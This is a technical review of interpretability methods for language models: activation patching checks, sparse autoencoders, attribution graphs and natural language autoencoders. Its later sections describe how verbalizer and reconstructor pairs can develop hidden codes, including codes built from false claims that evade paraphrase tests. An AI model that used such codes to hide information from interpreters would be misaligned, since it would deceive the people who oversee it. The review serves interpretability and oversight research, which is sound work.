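*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The library includes a check that flags any patched activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. The check then labels the divergence harmless if the patch's effect is less than 10% of the original difference in score between two responses, and harmful otherwise.

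Both steps have problems. The reward models that Nadaf studied have activations with 4,096 numbers. If natural activations follow the bell-shaped distribution that the check assumes, a typical one has a distance of about √4,096, or 64, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation. The second step then labels a patch harmful if its effect is large, even if the patch works through the model's usual mechanism. A patch whose side effect appears only in another context would be labelled harmless. Nadaf's experiments don't test these labels.

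In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance checks on models with known hidden pathways. They planted 24 artificial units at a time in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The units stay silent on every test prompt, so they don't affect the model's ordinary decisions, but an intervention can switch them on. If an intervention produces the intended answer and the answer changes back when the researchers disable these units, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

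An intervention's distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether its success was genuine. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", successes through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small intervention change the model's choice, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance did well in some settings and worse than guessing in others. Distance was more informative when Liu and Chen included failed interventions, but a tester usually wants to know whether to trust a success.

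### Checking what happens after the patch

Liu and Chen check for unusual activity in later layers. They record each later neuron's range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeat the intervention while keeping each one within its range. If the model's preference for the answer mostly disappears, the intervention depended on unusual activity. In the small network, this check would hold unit 3 at 0 and show that the first patched run depended on unusual activity. It would leave the second run unchanged because unit 1 is already within its range.

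The table shows results for the two largest models on the "he" or "she" task. Each score is the chance that a check rates a random success through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a random genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows a version of the check that first moves each later layer's activations closer to natural ones, which can reveal unusual combinations.

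| Model | Effect of the hidden pathway on neurons | Distance to nearest natural activation | Limit each neuron | Adjust combinations, then limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Pushes them out of range | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Keeps them in range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pushes them out of range | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Keeps them in range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

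The scores are high partly because the check looks for neurons outside their range, which is where these pathways push them. Pathways that keep every neuron in range are a harder test. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the version that adjusts combinations detected these pathways better, scoring 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Qwen. On the "he" or "she" task, none of the checks worked reliably for Qwen.

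Grant and colleagues propose another check, which isolates the unnatural part of a patched activation and adds it to several other natural activations to test whether the model's outputs change in those contexts. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen found that this check flagged only 4% of harmless divergences at a threshold that caught 90% of harmful ones, while the distance measures flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones. In language models, the check's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

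### Moving activations back towards the natural range

A tester can also try to remove divergence by projection, which replaces the patched activation with the closest point in the natural range. In the small network, Grant and colleagues define the range for class A as every mixture of its two natural activations. Projection then changes both patched activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the answer goes back to B. They take this to confirm that the patch worked only because of divergence.

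But (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the average of the two natural class A activations, and the network classifies it as B. The projection has replaced one activation that the network never produces with another that it never produces. The failure therefore doesn't show that a more realistic patch would also fail.

Luo and colleagues learned the natural range of activations from data by training a diffusion model, the kind often used to generate images, on a billion activations from a Llama model. To correct a steered activation, they add random noise and have the diffusion model remove it, which brings the activation closer to realistic ones. At the same steering strength, the corrected activations led to more fluent text. That makes steering more useful, but fluent text can still come from a mechanism the Llama model doesn't normally use.

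The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Grant, discourages divergence while DAS learns which directions to swap. The network from the previous section adds a + b to c. If a swap is supposed to produce a + b = 9 and c = 3, the tester finds natural inputs with those values, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3), and averages their activations. The loss penalises differences in position or direction between the swapped activation and this average.

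Adding a small amount of this loss to the usual training objective reduced divergence in a language model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the directions holding the algorithm's variables, using artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 features of pure noise. Compared with ordinary DAS training, this version cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 0.9988 rather than 0.997.

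The alignments trained with this loss also worked better on groups of classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 alignments, divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on new groups. This is a practical reason to reduce divergence, although the evidence comes from a very simple setting. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. Liu and Chen found small changes that succeeded, which supports that warning.

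Liu and Chen instead penalise unusual activity in the layers after the swap. Without a penalty, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mostly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In GPT-2, the penalty reduced this share from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was not enough when the researchers barred DAS from the main directions that the model uses for the task. DAS still succeeded sometimes, and at least 92% of those successes relied on the planted pathways.

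### Unmodified language models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen also ran their check on the original models. At most 0.8% of successes with standard patching and DAS depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. In models with planted pathways, the same check had caught 80 to 94% of successes through pathways that push neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those through pathways that keep them in range. The low rate in the original models is therefore good evidence against pathways that push neurons out of range in these tasks, but almost no evidence against pathways that keep them in range.

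Liu and Chen found one exception. When they barred DAS from using the direction it would normally learn and the main direction in which the activations vary, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" or "are" in Qwen depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. They call these 49 cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may have reacted to the check itself.

Steering can take activations much further from normal. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, when the examples in its prompt pair words with the wrong answers. If such a vector recreates the model's activation from a prompt with correct examples, copying that activation should also work, and so should a vector of the same size as the natural difference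 between the activations on the two prompts.

Neither did. In the table, 1 is the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

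At full size, the vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors of the same size had larger effects than the task's vector, so the effect was not specific to that vector. In Llama, only the task's vector worked. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, and they changed only the last position in the prompt. The model may store the task at other positions or build it up over several layers.

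They contrast this with an edit that the model did use as intended. They trained a version of Qwen to track a state through a series of moves and write down each new state. One part of the state depended on the order of the moves. They changed this part in the model's activations but left the written text unchanged, then checked whether the model applied the next move to the changed state.

It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edited state and changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. A vector that only pushed the model towards one answer would have failed this test, because the correct answer depended on the move.

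## Replacing activations with sparse reconstructions

Swapping an activation can show that it matters, but not what information it contains. Sparse autoencoders divide an activation into parts that people can try to name. To test whether these parts capture what the model uses, a researcher can rebuild the activation from them, replace the original with the rebuilt version, and see whether the model still works.

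### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder has a learned dictionary of directions, called features. It gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most of them, and adds up the rest. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as:

activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here each v is a feature's direction, each f is its strength (never negative), and b is a constant. The error is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. Training favours small errors and few active features.

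Suppose an activation is (3.1, 4), b is 0, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third feature at strength 5 gives (3, 4), with an error of (0.1, 0). The first two features together could rebuild the activation exactly, but the reconstruction would be less sparse.

### Loss recovered

The standard test replaces a layer's activations with their reconstructions and measures how much the model's prediction loss rises. Researchers often score the result by loss recovered, as in causal scrubbing, but they use the loss with the activations set to zero as the baseline.

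If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero, the score is (12 − 3.3) / (12 − 3.0), or 97%. But perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises 35%, from about 20 to 27. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activations leaves the model barely able to predict text, which makes the denominator very large.

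Comparing the loss with a smaller model's gives a better sense of the damage. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) replaced the activations of one middle layer in Pythia-6.9B with reconstructions, and the loss rose from 2.97 to 3.20. The intact Pythia-1.4B, which has about a fifth as many parameters, had a loss of 3.19. If zeroing the layer had given a loss of 12, loss recovered would still have been 97%. These autoencoders were fairly small, so larger ones might do less damage.

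An unchanged loss doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, because the loss depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose that word has a probability of 0.3 both before and after the replacement, but the most likely wrong word changes from "dog" to "cat". The loss stays the same even though the model now makes a different mistake.

### Errors that do more harm than random ones

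In 2024, researchers tested whether the size of the reconstruction error explains the damage to the model's predictions. They replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with their sparse reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when they replaced the activation of only one token. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

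The reconstruction errors were therefore not just noise. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random change to the activations, and others did far more. But this comparison may exaggerate the problem, because a random change in a space with hundreds of dimensions could be mostly in directions that don't affect later layers.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) later found more structure in the errors. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may leave many of the same gaps.

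### One direction that hides the others

Another common score is variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. Delisle and Tan show that it can be almost meaningless when a model has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values can put nearly all of the variance along one direction.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 0.112% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction. The autoencoder missed 33% of this remainder, but the missed part was only 0.037% of the total variance, so the autoencoder still explained 99.96%. To avoid this problem, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back unchanged after the reconstruction. The table compares this "bypass" with ordinary training.

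| Model | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the main direction | Rise in loss | Rise in loss with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Gemma had the lowest variance explained but one of the smallest rises in loss. The bypass reduced the rise by 44% in Qwen and by much less in the other models.

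Some published dictionaries don't have this problem. For OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, which normalise each activation first, the two ways of measuring the error gave nearly the same result. For Qwen Scope, a published set of autoencoders, the error outside the main direction was typically about 99 times the reported error, but the gap almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded extremely large activations.

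### When removing a feature creates the damage

Researchers also measure a feature's importance by setting its strength to zero and recording the rise in loss. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. If the top 50 were important parts of GPT-2, they should have been among the easiest to find again.

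They attribute this to several features each rebuilding part of the dominant direction, while their components in other directions cancel out. Suppose the activation is (8, 0), and the autoencoder rebuilds it from the features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 5. They contribute (4, 3) and (4, −3). Removing the second feature leaves (4, 3), whose second component was 0 in both the original activation and the full reconstruction.

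To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature that pointed away from the dominant direction. In the four models they tested, this caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. Much of the features' apparent importance therefore seems to come from the unbalanced activation that the test creates, rather than from information the features carry.

The choice of replacement matters here too. When they replaced a feature's strength with other nonzero values it had taken, rather than with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match in another autoencoder. For Pythia-1.4B, the figure was only 27.5%, so more realistic values don't always solve the problem.

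Delisle and Tan also tested whether the top features could change a specific behaviour. They copied the strengths of five features from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to make the model switch between "is" and "are". The edit also had to leave the verb unchanged when the sentences differed only in a noun other than the subject. Edits using features from the original top 50 never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When the researchers excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rates rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction was weaker, about 65% of edits worked with either ranking.

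### Labels play no part in the reconstruction

Even a perfect reconstruction is no evidence that the features are labeled correctly, because the calculation uses only their directions and strengths. Swapping the labels "Texas" and "punctuation" would leave every reconstruction and every loss unchanged.

People or language models usually label each feature after training, by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. They can test a label by using it to predict where the feature will activate in other texts. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely occurs alongside it.

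In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mislabeled a feature while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. From examples of text, they thought it represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The problem 17 + 28 distinguishes the two labels because the sum ends in 5 but the numbers end in 7 and 8. The researchers could check all 10,000 problems for two-digit addition, but there is no complete list of inputs to check for a label like "harmful request".

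The directions can also be wrong. If "Paris" and "France" usually occur together, an autoencoder can use one active feature instead of two by mixing them into a single direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders mix correlated features this way when they allow too few active features, and that most commonly used ones allow too few. The mixing improves reconstruction, so a better reconstruction score can come with worse features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can stop improving while the directions learned from different random seeds still differ.

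### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output using a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced every MLP with these predictions to get a replacement model, which still uses the original attention layers.

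Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy words did not raise the score. They trained the transcoder on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it also processed activations that contained its own earlier errors.

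To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more accurate version called a local replacement model. They record what the transcoder gets wrong on that prompt and add it back as a fixed correction. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly.

That match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 on the original prompt and the transcoder predicts 8, so the local model adds a correction of 2 to match it. If a change earlier in the model lowers the MLP's output to 4 but the transcoder's prediction only to 7, the local model gives 7 + 2 = 9 instead of 4. A rerun with a changed activation can reveal this difference.

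### From graph to experiment: the Dallas case

An attribution graph shows how features in the local replacement model contribute to each other and to the output. One feature's contribution to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Researchers remove the less influential features, then group similar ones by hand. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides an open library for building and testing these graphs. Its developers have tried the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

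The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The experiment that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" tested one such hypothesis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had built a graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In this graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features then both promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

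The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring what happened when they changed the features in the original model:

| Change to the features | Result in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Answers with other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Gives words that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". This is good evidence that the model handles the state and the request for a capital separately.

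The output "Sacramento" is especially informative because simply damaging the model would be unlikely to produce it. But the test is not fully independent of the replacement model, because the changed features belong to the transcoder, as Šekrst and Geld note.

The swap also does not show whether the model looked up California's capital or the added features pushed it directly towards "Sacramento". Researchers could test this by activating the same features in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the answer changed to "Los Angeles", a direct push towards "Sacramento" could not explain the change.

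### How strong the interventions were

To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set its strength to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero, although these strengths are never negative in normal use. If a feature has strength 4, multiplying by −1 gives −4, which is twice as large a change as setting it to zero.

Some features needed stronger changes. Ameisen and colleagues studied how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the feature for putting an A in the second position had only a minor effect, and they had to multiply its strength by −5 to get a clear one. When they added inactive features, they often used strengths well above the usual level. In the capitals experiment, Lindsey and colleagues needed larger additions for places that were not US states, and they suggest that these features fit less naturally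 into the circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such strong changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If other parts of the model still represent "Texas", removing the known features may not be enough to change the answer. But a large change can also work through a route the model does not normally use, as strong steering vectors can. The successful swap shows these features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contributed at their normal strength.

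The researchers also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for testing whether a mechanism exists, but it makes the reported effect larger than a typical one.

### How often the predictions held

Some predictions in these experiments can hardly fail. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. The direct effect of A on B follows almost automatically from the transcoder's weights and the fixed attention patterns. The effects on C and on the word are the informative results, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

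For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in other features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted and actual effects were in the same order. The graphs therefore predicted fairly well which effects would be large, though this figure includes some of the nearly automatic effects.

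One layer after the change, the resulting changes in the original and local replacement models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). Predictions then became worse from layer to layer. The predicted size of the change deteriorated more than its direction, and larger dictionaries made this worse.

The addition experiments also had mixed results. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 for 36 + 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it answer 92, as if both numbers ended in 6, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the approximate size would not, but this logic did not reliably predict the new digit.

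Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found a similar limit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should choose a number above 11. The text examples for one influential feature suggested it detected later years. But when measured, it promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire suggests the feature may behave differently in isolation than in combination with others.

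Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including Dallas, come from that quarter. These cases show that the method can find real mechanisms, but not that a new graph is likely to be right.

### What the graphs leave out

In a graph, the fixed corrections appear as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so an explanation can't be traced back past them. In one example, a user used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

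Errors left out of an explanation can still matter to the model. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to build circuits for matching verbs to their subjects. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, compared with about 1,500 when they used neurons. But the 100 could include error nodes, which contain everything the autoencoder missed at a given point in the model. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those from the MLPs and attention layers did less harm. The small circuit's success therefore depended partly on information that nobody had interpreted.

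Even a transcoder with no error could reach the right output by different steps than the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer had a path through seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it describes the wrong process if the original model builds up the signal over several layers.

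The graphs also show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names switch these features off. To explain why the model answered, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph unless the researcher adds them.

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it follows "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through the features that produce them.

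## Rebuilding activations from a description in words

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes an activation in English, and another has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, doesn't use labels in its reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and trained them for three Claude models.

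A good reconstruction shows that the description contains a lot of information about the activation. But scoring the reconstruction only compares two activations and doesn't check the model's output, so it isn't a rerun test. To run one with an NLA, researchers have to edit the description and put the resulting change back into the model.

### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the model under study. They work in three steps:

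1. **Describe.** The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation takes the place of one token in the prompt, and the verbalizer writes a few short passages about it.
2. **Rebuild.** The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.
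3. **Compare.** The squared distance between the original and the reconstruction is the error.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to mean activation)

If these averages are 0.12 and 0.40, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40, or 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0.

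Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer would never have received a later layer's activation in place of a word and would write nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that broke off at random points and wrote what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the texts, so its summaries were guesses, but training on them still gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

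In the main stage, the verbalizer and reconstructor train together. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error, while the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start. By the end, the FVE had risen to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction score doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable.

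### Right themes, invented details

The descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to answer questions with known answers, and performance improved on five kinds of test. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus had a lower FVE than the other two but did best on four of the five tests, so the FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

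Many claims in the descriptions were false, and their share stayed roughly the same throughout training. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

To see whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured the increase in error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers recommend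 reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims.

### Whether the text depends on the activation

Since the verbalizer is a complete language model, it might work out what the original text was about and then add whatever usually goes with such a text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that it does more than this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used three versions of each of four open models, and each version had learned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. NLAs trained on the original models named the right secret at 12 to 25% of positions and another version's secret at no more than 2.8%. All three versions of a model received the same prompts, which contained none of these words, so the difference must have come from the activations.

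Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". At the most informative position, 80 to 87% of the NLA's descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word. The rate was still 77 to 82% in cases where the NLA never named the expected word when given only the activation for the third word ("woman").

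Both experiments show that the descriptions contain information from the activation, but not that they correctly describe how the model uses that information.

### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a code that works between them but misleads a human reader. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

To look for less obvious codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their main points or translated them into French. These changes should keep the meaning but would remove information hidden in the exact wording. They lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training.

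Denamganaï (2026) got a similar result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a published NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A typical paraphrase by another model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one from a different conversation, but 5% of paraphrases moved it more than a quarter as far. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2% as far.

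But a code can also be made of ordinary claims that are false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "copper" whenever the activation represents silver, and the reconstructor learns to treat "copper" as silver. A paraphrase or translation would still mention copper, so the FVE would stay high.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes made of false claims in all five standard training runs on small artificial models. The models read texts made from templates, so the true content was known exactly. Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output exposed the codes. Changing a coded claim affected the reconstruction in 53 to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23% with the new one. True claims kept their effect with the new reconstructor. One code used a detail that the model had not yet read, so the claim couldn't have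 described anything in the activation.

Paraphrasing and translation can miss such codes, so testers should also try an independently trained reconstructor. These artificial texts were far simpler than real ones, and the result doesn't show that NLAs for Claude use such codes.

### Starting from false descriptions

Another experiment tested how much an NLA depends on a truthful warm start. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with the same code and data. One learned from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from statements that Claude was told to make related to the text but entirely false. For example, Claude described a Latin American textile craft as an invention of Portuguese fishing villages.

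In the table, a plausible claim is one that a judge model considered true of the text.

| Measure | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Joint training almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but nearly all the claims from the NLA with the false start remained false. The other NLA's claims became less accurate during joint training, even as its reconstructions improved.

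The false descriptions still contained useful information. They usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also reveal the topic. If Claude invents one kind of falsehood for craft workshops and another for recipes, the reconstructor can learn to tell the topics apart even when every claim is false.

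Training removed text that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers ended every summary with the same sentence about destroying Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It didn't help distinguish one activation from another, and it took up space in a description of limited length. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

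The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but its claims were far more accurate, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to the accuracy of NLAs for Claude. They do show that an NLA can reach a high FVE even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

### One false claim in a good description

Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a true description from a false one. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor rebuilt an activation from the NLA's description and from eight rival descriptions. The NLA's description won a comparison if its reconstruction was closer to the real activation than the rival's was.

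The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Against rivals that changed a single claim, it won only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations (95% confidence interval 47.1 to 72.8%, with chance at 50%). In one case, the original description said the user was asking about trademark rules, and the rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright".

The reconstruction was already about 22° away from the real activation. The table shows how much further away each change moved it on average.

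| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Make one claim false | 0.06° |
| Paraphrase lightly, keeping every claim | 1.78° |
| Use the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in different words therefore did more harm than a false one in almost the same words. Geometry explains why a single word matters so little. Changing one word typically moved the reconstruction by 1.6°, nearly at right angles to the existing error. If the angle is exactly 90°, the new error follows from

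cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives about 22.06°. The change to the description is visible in the reconstruction, but it hardly affects the distance to the real activation.

The test favoured the NLA in one way, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and the comparison used the real activation, which a human reader can't interpret directly. But it may also have been unfair to the NLA, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true, and NLAs often invent details. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, changing one to the other replaces one false claim with another, and even a good reconstructor wouldn't be expected to match the real activation better with the original. The success rate for claims that were true could therefore be higher than 60.2%.

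Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from an NLA for the same model and found that only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. That figure is a lower limit, because in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Further tests suggested that many of the specific facts were hardly present in the activation at all. If so, the verbalizer must have made up those details, and they would not have helped the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

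### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures occur because reconstruction only tests whether a description identifies an activation well enough to rebuild it. A description can pass that test and still be wrong about what the activation does.

A description might list words that occur with the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim about softening bad news doesn't change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction. All three versions could score about the same, though only one is a true explanation.

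The claim-deletion results fit this argument. False claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close the words are to the activation's content. True claims are usually closest, which would explain why they mattered most. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the deleted claims were all about the text. None was about what the model was doing with the text, so the experiment gives no evidence about the most important claims in an explanation.

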